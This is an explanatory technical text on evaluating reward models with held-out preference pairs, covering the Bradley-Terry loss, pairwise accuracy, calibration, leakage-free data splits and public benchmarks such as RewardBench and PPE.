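# Evaluating reward models on held-out preference data before and after training

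## What a reward model predicts and how it is scored on preference pairs

A reward model scores or compares responses to a prompt. Developers use reward models to train other language models or to pick the best of several outputs. Most reward models learn from preference data, in which each record shows which of two responses somebody liked better. To evaluate a reward model on held-out preference data, a developer keeps some of those records out of training and counts how often the model's choice matches the record, both before and after training. A higher count after training is the usual evidence that training improved the model.

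Reward models exist because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A program can check a sum but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful, yet most readers could say which of two letters is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgments to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. Researchers call the language model in this last step the policy.

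A policy learns whatever its reward model rewards, so it can pick up the reward model's faults. Yet Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) observed in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* that researchers had documented and evaluated policies extensively but had given far less attention to the reward models used to train them.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (preferred) and one labelled rejected. For the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?", the chosen response might give times for a soft and a hard yolk, while the rejected response might explain how to buy eggs. The labels record only which response was preferred over the other, so both may be good or both bad.

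The labels usually come from people and sometimes from another language model. Annotators may see more than two responses at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced 6 to 36 pairs.

An alternative is to have annotators rate each response separately, say from one to five, and train the model to predict those ratings. Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that different annotators give inconsistent scores to similar outputs, which makes a model fitted to absolute scores worse. Pairs are appealing in large part because a strict annotator and a lenient one may still agree on which of two responses is better.

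### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model gives each response a single number as its score. It is normally a language model with a small added layer, called the head, which turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into that score. The head usually reads the representation at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) of the response. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from a model they had already trained to write summaries and added a head with random initial weights. The language model could already process text well, but the head had not yet learned anything about preferences.

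A scalar reward model scores the two responses of a pair separately. The comparison comes afterwards, when the evaluator checks which number is higher.

A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a verdict or score. The evaluator gives it instructions, the prompt and usually both responses, and it writes which response is better, often after a short explanation. Lambert reproduces a widely used set of instructions from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat models. They tell the model to give a final verdict of A, B or a tie and to disregard the order and length of the responses. Such instructions are necessary because a generative model reads both responses together, so its verdict can change when they swap places. This cannot happen with a scalar model that scores each response alone.

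Any capable language model can do this job without training on preference data, and is then called a zero-shot judge. *Llama 2* (2023) used GPT-4 this way, with a prompt that did little more than ask it to choose the better of answers A and B. Other developers train generative models specifically to judge, and, like developers of scalar models, they then need to know whether the training helped.

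### From scores to probabilities

Scalar reward models mostly learn through a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and that the probability of A winning a comparison against B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A reward model's score r can be any number, including a negative one, so researchers set p = e^r, which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives

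P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected response 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts about a 69% chance that an annotator would prefer the chosen response.

Training needs a penalty that shrinks as this probability grows. The standard one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

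loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

For the pair above, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had preferred the other response, the model would have given that choice a probability of 0.31, and the loss would have been about 1.17. Two equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. This is a useful baseline for reading training logs, since a model that scores both responses equally on every pair has this average loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the training pairs.

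### Why only score differences count

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same probability and loss as 1.2 and 0.4. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts, so adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting three from every response to another would not change it. The training objective therefore does not imply that an answer to a cooking question with a score of 2.0 is better than an answer to a legal question with a score of 1.0.

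Developers handle this freedom differently. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *Or Else*, left the zero point as it was after training and did not treat a positive score as a sign of success. Scores can still be comparable across prompts in practice. For *Llama 2*, three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores followed the ratings well. The loss does not guarantee this for other models.

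The evaluator therefore has to check which response in each pair scores higher. The average score of the chosen responses could rise from 0.1 before training to 2.3 after it without the model improving, since the scores of the rejected responses could rise just as much.

### Pairwise accuracy, chance level and calibration

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model favours the chosen response, which for a scalar model means giving it the higher score. A model that orders 700 of 1,000 pairs as the labels do has an accuracy of 70%. Evaluators should say how they count ties. Rane and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the chosen response scores strictly higher, so a model that gives every response the same score has an accuracy of zero.

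An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing. With two responses, chance is 50%, so a model at 55% is only 5 percentage points better than guessing. Some tests instead present one right response among four, where chance is 25% and 55% would be a respectable result.

Accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are. Doubling every score leaves all the pairs in the same order and the accuracy unchanged, but it makes the model's probabilities more extreme. Whether those probabilities deserve belief is a matter of calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model favours one response with a probability of about 0.7 in each of 1,000 pairs, the labels should bear it out in about 700 of them. (*Llama 2* also describes its reward models as "well calibrated", but there the phrase refers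 to the match between scores and seven-point ratings.)

Two models can have the same accuracy and very different calibration. Suppose both get 70% of pairs right, but one always gives its preferred response a probability of 0.7 and the other always gives it 0.99. The average loss is about 0.61 for the first and 1.39 for the second, which is twice the loss of a model that always gives 0.5, because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. The two may work equally well for ranking a handful of responses, but the first would be much better for uses that depend on the size of the score difference, such as discarding doubtful pairs.

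### Training, development and test sets

The training set is the pairs a developer trains the model on. Accuracy on these pairs cannot show that the model learned anything general, because a model with enough parameters can lower its loss by memorising which response carried which label. For example, Rane and colleagues trained a head of about one million parameters on three passes through 8,000 pairs and reported an accuracy of 60–61%, which they marked as "in-sample". The head fitted its training data somewhat better than chance. Its accuracy on new pairs is unknown, but would more likely be lower than higher.

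The pairs from one ranking are closely related, since each response appears in several of them. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the model overfit in a single pass, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training pairs that did not carry over to others. Results on the training pairs alone would not have revealed this. The researchers then processed all the pairs from a prompt together, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports much better accuracy and loss on validation data as a result. According to Lambert, most developers now make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

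Held-out data is preference data that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to measure the model. A development set helps the developer choose settings or checkpoints (saved versions of the model from different points in training), while a test set has not influenced any choice about the model. The distinction matters because choosing a checkpoint by its score can make that score misleadingly high. If ten checkpoints are equally good, their accuracies on a few hundred pairs will still differ by a point or two through luck. A developer who keeps the highest scorer and reports its score is therefore reporting a result that is partly due to luck. Papers often call a development set a "validation set", and some report their final results on it, so readers need to check how each paper used it.

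### A short history

From 2020 to 2022, researchers mostly measured reward models on validation splits of the data they had collected for training. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models of different sizes and found that doubling the training data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. They also tested reward models on news summaries and on summaries in which they had reversed the participants' roles. In 2023, *Llama 2* reported accuracies on several named sets, some of them Meta's own. Public benchmarks followed in 2024, beginning with RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, who noted that several popular new preference datasets had no test sets. Researchers have since published benchmarks for mathematics, languages other than English, images, and agents that use computers.

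### The procedure in outline

The data and the models have changed a good deal since 2020, but a sound evaluation still comes down to a few steps:

1. Set preference data aside before training begins.
2. Check it for wrong labels and for overlap with the training data.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on it before training.
4. Train the model, and use only the development set to choose settings and checkpoints.
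5. Measure the accuracy again on the same pairs, in the same way.
6. Report the result for each evaluation set separately.

The measurements before and after training must use the same pairs because some pairs are much harder than others. Meta's reward models were most accurate where annotators had marked one response as "significantly better", and their accuracy fell steadily as the two responses became more alike. A developer who tested the untrained model on hard pairs and the trained model on easy ones could report a large gain even if training had not improved the model.

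## Setting aside preference data before training

A developer who has collected preference pairs must decide which of them the model will never train on. Several pairs often share a prompt, a response or a conversation. If the developer shuffles the pairs and moves a tenth of them to a separate file, these related pairs end up split between the training and test sets. A random split like this works only when every pair is independent of the others.

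### Why a random split of pairs fails

Suppose an annotator reads three responses to "How long should I boil an egg?" and ranks A above B and B above C. The ranking yields three pairs:

| Chosen | Rejected | Random split of pairs | Split by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | training | test |
| B | C | training | test |
| A | C | test | test |

After the random split, a scalar reward model that has learned both training pairs scores A above B and B above C. Because its scores are numbers, it must also score A above C. It would get the test pair right even if it had only memorised three scores, so the correct answer doesn't show how it would judge advice on cooking rice.

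A random split normally puts pairs from the same prompt in both the training and test sets. If 20% of pairs go to the test set and every prompt has two pairs, there is an 80% chance that a test pair's companion is in training. If a prompt has four ranked responses, they form six pairs, and the chance that at least one of a test pair's five companions is in training is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97%.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal representations, to predict which responses people preferred. The first version made two rows from each pair of responses and split the rows at random between the training and test sets. For a probe that used the difference between the two responses' representations, the second row was the first with its sign reversed, so the test set contained exact negatives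 of training rows. When both rows from each pair were kept in the same set, this probe reached 56.5%, and 60.6% after a correction to how the software shortened long texts.

A second probe judged responses one at a time, and for 74% of its test responses, the other response in the pair was in the training set. This leak lowered accuracy. The probe had learned features specific to each pair, such as the shared conversation, so it tended to give a test response the same label as its partner, which is always wrong. It scored above chance once the split kept pairs together. Developers therefore cannot rely on a suspiciously high score to reveal a bad split.

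### Splitting by prompt or conversation

The remedy is to assign each distinct prompt to training, development or test and put all its pairs in that set. Developers can ignore capitalization and extra spaces when comparing prompts, so that trivially different copies count as one. Reworded copies are harder to find. Many developers assign prompts with a hash, a fixed function that turns text into a random-looking number, so that pairs collected later for an old prompt go into the same set as the earlier ones.

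Each conversation should go entirely into either the training set or the held-out set. If annotators compare responses at each of three turns, the prompt for the third turn contains the first two turns in full. A program that splits the data by prompt would count three different prompts and could separate them, although they share most of their text.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI split the data by user ID, an even larger unit, so the validation and test sets contained nothing from customers whose data was in the training set (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It also took at most 200 prompts from each user and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another. Somebody who sends hundreds of prompts probably reuses a few templates, so splitting by prompt alone would put copies of the same template in both the training and held-out sets.

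Merging datasets that share prompts can put the same prompt on both sides of a careful split. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) used 148,211 pairs, of which 24,806 formed a "confirmation" set for the main comparison. Most of the confirmation pairs came from UltraFeedback and UltraFeedback-Binarized, two versions of one collection. About 9% of the confirmation pairs had prompts that also occurred in the training, validation or test data, and excluding them left 22,561.

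The developer can check the split with a few lines of code that count the prompts, conversations or users with pairs on more than one side, and the count must be zero.

### What else a developer can hold out

A split by prompt produces an in-distribution test set, one drawn from the same sources as the training data. Good accuracy on it supports the claim that the model can judge new prompts of the same kind, with responses from the same models and labels from the same people. A broader claim needs an out-of-distribution set, which comes from different sources. Developers can often make one from their own data by keeping a whole source out of training:

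| Held out of training | What good accuracy supports |
|---|---|
| Some annotators | The model predicts the preferences of people who did not label its training data |
| Some of the models that wrote the responses | It can judge the outputs of other models, such as a later policy |
| Some topics | It can judge subjects that were absent from training |
| The most recent period | It can judge data that arrives after training |

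Holding out the most recent data comes closest to real use, since a reward model scores responses written after its training data. But the results are the hardest to interpret. The developer may have changed the annotators, their instructions and the models that write the responses between the training and held-out periods, and a drop in accuracy would not show which change caused it.

All these splits must still keep training and test prompts separate. Suppose a developer with 10,000 pairs holds out 20% of the prompts and 20% of the annotators. If annotators received prompts at random, about 6,400 pairs combine a training prompt with a training annotator. Another 1,600 have new prompts and familiar annotators, and 400 have new prompts and new annotators. The difference in accuracy between the last two groups estimates the effect of new annotators alone. The remaining 1,600 pairs have new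 annotators but familiar prompts, and the developer should leave them out of both training and testing. This discards 16% of the data, and a test set of 400 pairs is small.

### An early test with new annotators

In 2022, OpenAI held out annotators to evaluate reward models based on GPT-3. The researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels of four groups and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been held out (five-fold cross-validation), and ran the procedure with three random seeds. The models predicted the preferences of held-out groups with 69.6% accuracy (±0.9) and those of the groups they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy (±0.4).

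Cross-validation suits this question because there are few annotators. OpenAI had about 40, so one group would have had around eight people, who might have had unusual tastes. Rotating which group is held out averages out the effect of any one group's tastes.

The drop of 2.8 percentage points suggests that the models had learned preferences that the labellers largely shared. The result is limited because all the labellers had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the held-out groups closely resembled the others. It is also unclear from the paper whether the 72.4% came from new pairs or from pairs the models had trained on. If the models had trained on them, part of the gap reflects memorisation, and the effect of new annotators was even smaller.

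### Early tests with new topics and edited responses

Two years before InstructGPT, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with the labellers on 62.4% of pairs, and the one with 6.7 billion agreed on 66.5%. The labellers agreed with one another on only 66.9%, so the larger model nearly matched their rate of agreement on a kind of text it had never trained on.

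The researchers also built a test set by asking labellers to improve existing summaries with as few changes as possible. They then checked whether the reward models preferred the edited versions. The smaller model preferred the edit 79.4% of the time and the larger one 82.8%, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. Pairs like these are hard to judge because the two responses are nearly identical, so a model has to detect the detail that the labeller improved.

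The overall figure hid a weakness in how the larger model judged shorter edits. When the improved summary was shorter than the original, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Another constructed test showed a similar weakness. The researchers gave the models two summaries of a post, one consisting of its title and the other of the same title written twice. The smaller model preferred the single title in 84.6% of cases and the larger model in only 58.4%, although the larger model did better on the news articles and the edits.

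The models are obsolete, but the tests are easy to copy. A few hundred edited pairs, with a record of which edits shortened the response, can reveal a length bias that might not show up in thousands of ordinary pairs.

### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

A preference pair can be unfamiliar because of its prompt, its responses or both. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested these cases separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They evaluated an existing reward model from the OpenAssistant project on the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. They then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

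Besides accuracy, they measured expected calibration error. To compute it, the evaluator sorts the model's predictions into ten bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. Lower is better. The results, averaged over the three languages, were:

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
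|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points, and translating the responses lowered it by more than 6. Translating the responses also made the model more overconfident, while translating the prompts slightly improved its calibration.

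In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, gradually raising the probability of a change. Shifted responses again did more damage than shifted prompts. With light scrambling, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was often wrong with high confidence. With heavy scrambling, confidence collapsed too, and calibration ended up better than on the original text. The dangerous responses are therefore the slightly unfamiliar ones. The translated responses behaved like text with about 15% of its words altered.

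LeVine and colleagues don't explain the difference they report between prompts and responses, but the way reward models work suggests a reason. An odd prompt may shift both responses' scores equally, which doesn't change which one the model prefers, while an odd response affects only its own score. The model may also have judged many summaries without relying much on the post, since even completely random prompts lowered its accuracy less than the researchers expected.

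The evidence comes from one small model and one task. Translation may also have introduced errors that changed which summary was better, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to incorrect labels rather than the model. The researchers say that scrambled words do not represent any real shift and that the original labels may not hold for heavily scrambled text.

### Including responses like the policy's

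Training the policy changes how it writes, so the reward model is likely to soon have to score responses that differ slightly from those in its own training data. A held-out set that contains only responses from before the policy's training can miss the resulting errors, even if its prompts are new.

Stiennon and colleagues found some direct evidence that such pairs are hard to judge. When both summaries came from policies they had trained with human feedback, their reward models agreed with the labellers on about 62% of pairs. That is above chance, but by a much smaller margin than the results on edited summaries would suggest. The researchers also collected new comparisons during the project. The training data for their last reward models included more than 8,000 pairs in which both summaries came from a policy trained against an earlier reward model.

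When a developer sets aside the test set, the final policy does not exist yet, but the model that will become the policy usually does. The developer can sample responses from that model for the held-out prompts, add samples from any policy trained in an earlier round, and have annotators compare them. Recording which model wrote each response takes almost no effort and lets the developer report accuracy for each source.

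Automatic detection is a poor substitute for these labels. LeVine and colleagues tried to recognise unfamiliar pairs from the overall level of the two scores. Given one pair with translated responses and one ordinary pair, their method picked out the translated one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A current design with two test sets

Developers now often evaluate reward models on both an in-distribution split of their own data and a public benchmark. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, did so to test a training method that uses the strength of preferences as well as their direction. Their data came from MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs on 5,323 prompts. They removed pairs with responses of more than 1,024 tokens, which left 9,846, and set aside 2,000 of these at random. Their out-of-distribution test was RewardBench 2, where most items require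 picking the one right response out of four, so chance accuracy is about 25%. They repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds, drawing a new split each time.

A third pass over the training data lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy on MultiPref from 74.2% to 70.9% but raised its RewardBench 2 score from 51.1% to 52.6%. Only the fall is much larger than the uncertainty in the figures. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the RewardBench 2 gains came mainly from the category for answers that stray from the prompt. They suspect that the third pass taught the model to spot such answers but also made it overfit to MultiPref. A developer who tested on only one of these sets would have missed the trade-off.

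Drawing 30 splits shows how much the result depends on which pairs land in the test set, which a single split cannot show. But with a fifth of the pairs in each test set, only about ten of the 9,846 would be left out of all 30, too few for a final check on untouched data. Anyone who copies the design should set aside a final test set before drawing the first split.

A second weakness of the design is that it may have put pairs from the same prompt in both the training and test data. Kaufmann and colleagues describe shuffling pairs, not prompts, and MultiPref has about two pairs per prompt. If every prompt had exactly two, then for around 80% of test pairs, the other pair from the same prompt would have been in the training data. Comparisons between training methods are probably still valid, since all the methods used the same kind of split, but the accuracies on MultiPref may not hold for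 new prompts.

### Fixing size, strata and roles in advance

A developer who has already seen some results will be tempted to define the test set in whatever way makes the model look best. It is safest to write down the definition and list the pairs in each set before training starts.

The size of a test set should depend on the precision the developer needs, not on a fixed share of the data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) used validation sets a tenth the size of the training sets, but its test sets had only 915 to 2,332 pairs, while its training sets had 17,708 to 115,396. At an accuracy of about 70%, the margin of error is roughly 2 percentage points with 2,000 independent test pairs and 9 with 100.

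The same arithmetic applies to strata, the subgroups for which the developer wants separate results, such as topics or response sources. If legal questions make up 2% of the prompts, a random test set of 1,000 pairs will contain about 20, too few to estimate accuracy reliably. The developer can hold out a larger share of the legal prompts, but must then weight the strata by their natural frequency when computing overall accuracy.

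Each set should also have only one role. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that tests six qualities of a response separately, including harmlessness and verbosity. For each quality, they used 1,000 validation examples to choose among three learning rates and measured accuracy on a separate test set of 1,000 or 1,038 examples. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* used a confirmation set in addition to the training, validation and test sets. An extra set like this is useful when a project runs for months and the developers have looked at the test set many times.

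The rules for discarding pairs belong in the same document, because they change what the accuracy means. In MultiPref, about 26% of the individual annotations were ties, and Kaufmann and colleagues ignored them in both training and evaluation. A length limit can also remove the only difference between two responses, which is easy to miss. In the probe study, a limit of 384 tokens cut off the ends of long texts and did this to 615 of 8,000 held-out pairs. A scalar reward model gives identical inputs the same score, so it could not have ordered those pairs correctly before or after training.

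## Choosing public evaluation sets

Public evaluation sets can help a developer compare a reward model with other people's models and test it on tasks missing from the developer's own data. A test set drawn from that data shows only whether training worked on that kind of data. Public sets differ a great deal in what they test, and a model can rank near the top on one and near the bottom on another.

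### The main general sets

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compares reward models on seven general sets. Two of the sets are parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and are best treated separately because they have different kinds of labels.

| Set | What it tests | Where the responses come from | What decides the label | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, trick questions, safety, reasoning | Mostly existing evaluation sets | How the pair was built, plus human checks | 50% |
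| RewardBench 2 | Six skills, including factuality and exact instructions | 20 language models and some human writers | A different check for each skill | 25%, except for Ties |
| RM-Bench | Small errors of content, whatever the style | Nearly identical responses, one with an error | Correctness | 50% |
| PPE human preference | What real users like | 20 language models on Chatbot Arena | Users' votes | 50% |
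| PPE correctness | Right and wrong answers | 32 responses to each prompt, from four models | Automatic checks | 50% for pairs |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of task | Language models | GPT-4 ratings, plus human checks | 50% for pairs, lower for longer lists |
| JudgeBench | Correctness on hard questions | Language models | Known answers | 50% |

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four sections. Lambert and colleagues built many of the pairs by matching a good response with one that was bad for a known reason. In the easiest chat pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected one. The code pairs match a correct program with a version that contains a bug. In some safety pairs, the chosen response refuses a dangerous request, and in others it answers a harmless question that contains an alarming word.

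The original overall score included a fifth section, Prior Sets, which contained test data from older preference datasets and counted at half weight. The best model in the 2024 paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, scored 89.0 with this section and would have scored 90.8 without it. Comparing RewardBench scores from different papers therefore requires checking which sections they include.

PPE's human preference part contains 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models and vote for one. Frick, Li and colleagues report in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* that the data covers more than 121 languages. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge, science and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses, so this part can measure both pairwise accuracy and how well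 a reward model picks a good response from a long list.

RM-Bench helps find reward models that favour polished writing over correct content. It has three difficulty levels. At the normal level the two responses match in style, and at the hard level the wrong response has the more attractive style. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 94.3% on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench it scored 88.9% at the easy level, 71.9% at normal and 42.1% at hard. Its hard-level score is worse than guessing, so style often outweighed content in this model's scores.

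### How RewardBench 2 was built

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* to be a harder test, with prompts that had not appeared in other evaluations. They started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865 after checking them by hand. About 70% of these come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of chats that users had agreed to share. The rest are safety prompts from an existing dataset and questions that the researchers wrote themselves.

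Each prompt outside the Ties domain has one chosen response and three rejected ones:

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses | How the researchers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program tested the rule |
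| Math | 183 | A wrong answer | Majority vote among models, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where they should refuse | Written criteria applied by GPT-4o, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | A manual check of the method, not of every item |
| Ties | 102 | They fall outside a set of several right answers | Manual check |

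The filters determine how far an evaluator can trust the labels. A program can tell with near certainty whether a response contains the letter u. Factuality labels are less reliable, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could both miss the same error. Malik and colleagues dropped the items that the two models labeled differently, about 30% of the total, and checked examples from the rest.

Some design choices prevent a reward model from picking the right response for the wrong reason. For precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. Otherwise, a brilliant answer that breaks the rule might be compared with a poor one that follows it, and it would be unclear which deserved the higher score. For Focus, a language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and the rejected responses answer the rewritten version. For example, if the original prompt asks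 for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, a rejected response might be a fluent account of the bomb's environmental effects.

The other domains that use generated responses draw on a wide range of language models, because a test with responses from only one family of models would favour reward models from that family. Malik and colleagues compared reward models on 977 prompts with responses from eight language models and found that each reward model slightly favoured text from the model it was built on or a related model.

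### Why one right response among four is harder

A scalar reward model gets a RewardBench 2 item right only if it scores the chosen response above all three rejected ones. If it scores the chosen response above any given rejected one 80% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of items right.

Actual accuracy tends to be higher than it would be if the three comparisons were independent, because they all involve the same chosen response. When the model scores that response too low, it may lose two or three comparisons at once, so the losses fall on fewer prompts. For example, a model that scores four responses at random ranks the right one first 25% of the time, whereas three independent comparisons would give an accuracy of 0.5³ = 12.5%.

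For a better estimate, suppose all the scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and the chosen response has a higher average score than the others. A reward model with 80% pairwise accuracy would then pick the right response from four about 61% of the time. For any score distribution, the result must lie between 40%, if the chosen response never loses to more than one of the others, and 80%, if it loses to all three whenever it loses to any.

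Malik and colleagues report that models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from harder material and part from the format alone. An evaluator can separate the two effects by splitting each RewardBench 2 item into three pairs and also reporting pairwise accuracy.

The lower chance level does have an advantage, since it makes a weak reward model easier to tell apart from one that guesses.

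### How RewardBench 2 scores Ties and averages the domains

The Ties domain tests how a reward model handles questions with several equally good answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" could train a policy to say "red" every time. The domain's score combines two conditions: the model must rate every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated right answers.

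Suppose a model scores the right answers red, green and violet at 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5, and the wrong answer brown at 0.9. The model meets both conditions because every right answer scores above the wrong one, and the gap between violet and brown (0.6) is larger than the spread among the right answers (0.5). If it scored red at 3.0 instead, the order would still be right, but the spread would grow to 1.5 and the model would fail the second condition. This is one of the few parts of a public benchmark that depends on the size of score differences, not only their direction.

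The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each prompt in a small domain counts for more. Ten more correct answers in precise instruction following raise the overall score by about one point, while ten more in Focus raise it by about a third of a point. Scores in small domains are also less certain. At an accuracy of 40%, the margin of error for the 160 instruction-following prompts is nearly 8 percentage points.

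Generative reward models need a different procedure. Malik and colleagues tried asking them to choose the best of the four responses and, separately, to rate each response from 1 to 10. The models often gave several responses the same rating, so a correct response that tied with one other for first place earned half a point. The researchers reported whichever method worked better for each model, which gives generative models a slight advantage in the ranking. A developer who tests a generative model before and after training should choose one method in advance and use it for both tests.

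### Labels of preference and labels of correctness

Public evaluation sets differ in how they determine the chosen response. In PPE's human preference part, it is the response a user liked better, while in PPE correctness and JudgeBench, it is the one with the right answer.

Correctness labels give reward models a definite target. Lambert and colleagues argue that when one answer is verifiably better, a good reward model should choose it every time. No model can reach 100% on human preferences, because people disagree. Malik and colleagues add that preference labels turn some group's tastes into a goal for developers. Correctness labels also expose errors that readers might miss, such as a wrong step in a confidently written proof.

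However, developers need reward models mainly for qualities that no program can check. A reward model that does well on mathematics and code may still judge tone poorly, and sets built from real users' votes do cover tone. Correctness sets also tend to reuse prompts from well-known tests, so a model is more likely to have seen them in training.

Two models can score about the same on one kind of label and far apart on the other. In the results that Liu and colleagues collected, the generative reward models J1-Llama-70B and DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 66.3% and 65.3% on PPE human preference, but 72.9% and 60.4% on PPE correctness. A developer who looked only at human preference would think the two nearly equal, although J1-Llama-70B is far better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

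RMB falls between the two approaches. GPT-4 rated the responses according to principles written for each request, and people then checked the data. A high score therefore means close agreement with GPT-4's judgments, which may differ from both users' tastes and the facts. For most purposes, a developer should use at least one set with checkable answers and one with human votes, without averaging their scores.

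### What happened when RewardBench scores rose

Parts of RewardBench were nearly solved from the start. In the 2024 paper, one model scored 99.4% on the Chat section, getting only two of 358 pairs wrong. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues a year later, the best earlier model scored 95.1% overall, and an experimental version of their own scored 97.8%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when so many models score near the top that it no longer separates them well.

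Liu and colleagues evaluated 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer sets. Models with higher RewardBench scores tended to do somewhat better on the newer sets. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, results on the newer sets sometimes improved, sometimes fell and sometimes hardly changed.

Two of the models show how large the discrepancy can be:

| Set | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
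|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.7 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.9 | 76.7 |
| PPE human preference | 63.1 | 52.3 |
| PPE correctness | 61.1 | 54.8 |
| RMB | 70.2 | 53.4 |
| RM-Bench | 70.5 | 65.9 |
| JudgeBench | 59.9 | 57.5 |

QRM-Gemma-2-27B was almost 10 points ahead on RewardBench and even further ahead on RewardBench 2, but it was behind on the other five sets. On PPE human preference it was barely better than guessing. Starling-RM-34B, by contrast, had the lowest score on RewardBench and the highest on RMB of the 24 earlier scalar models for which Liu and colleagues give full results.

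One likely reason is that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Small changes to one successful recipe could raise the RewardBench score without making the model a better judge in general. Malik and colleagues also suspected that other developers had tuned their models to RewardBench, because RewardBench scores correlated less closely with RewardBench 2 scores for those developers' models than for the team's own.

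### How closely the benchmarks agree

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if the paired scores lie exactly on a rising line and about 0 if they have no linear relationship. The first column below gives correlations calculated from the scores that Liu and colleagues published for the 24 scalar models. The second gives the correlations that Malik and colleagues reported for 17 reward models they trained.

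| Correlation of RewardBench with | 24 public models | 17 models by Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| PPE correctness | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| JudgeBench | 0.42 | not reported |
| RM-Bench | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| RMB | 0.05 | not reported |
| PPE human preference | −0.03 | 0.94 |

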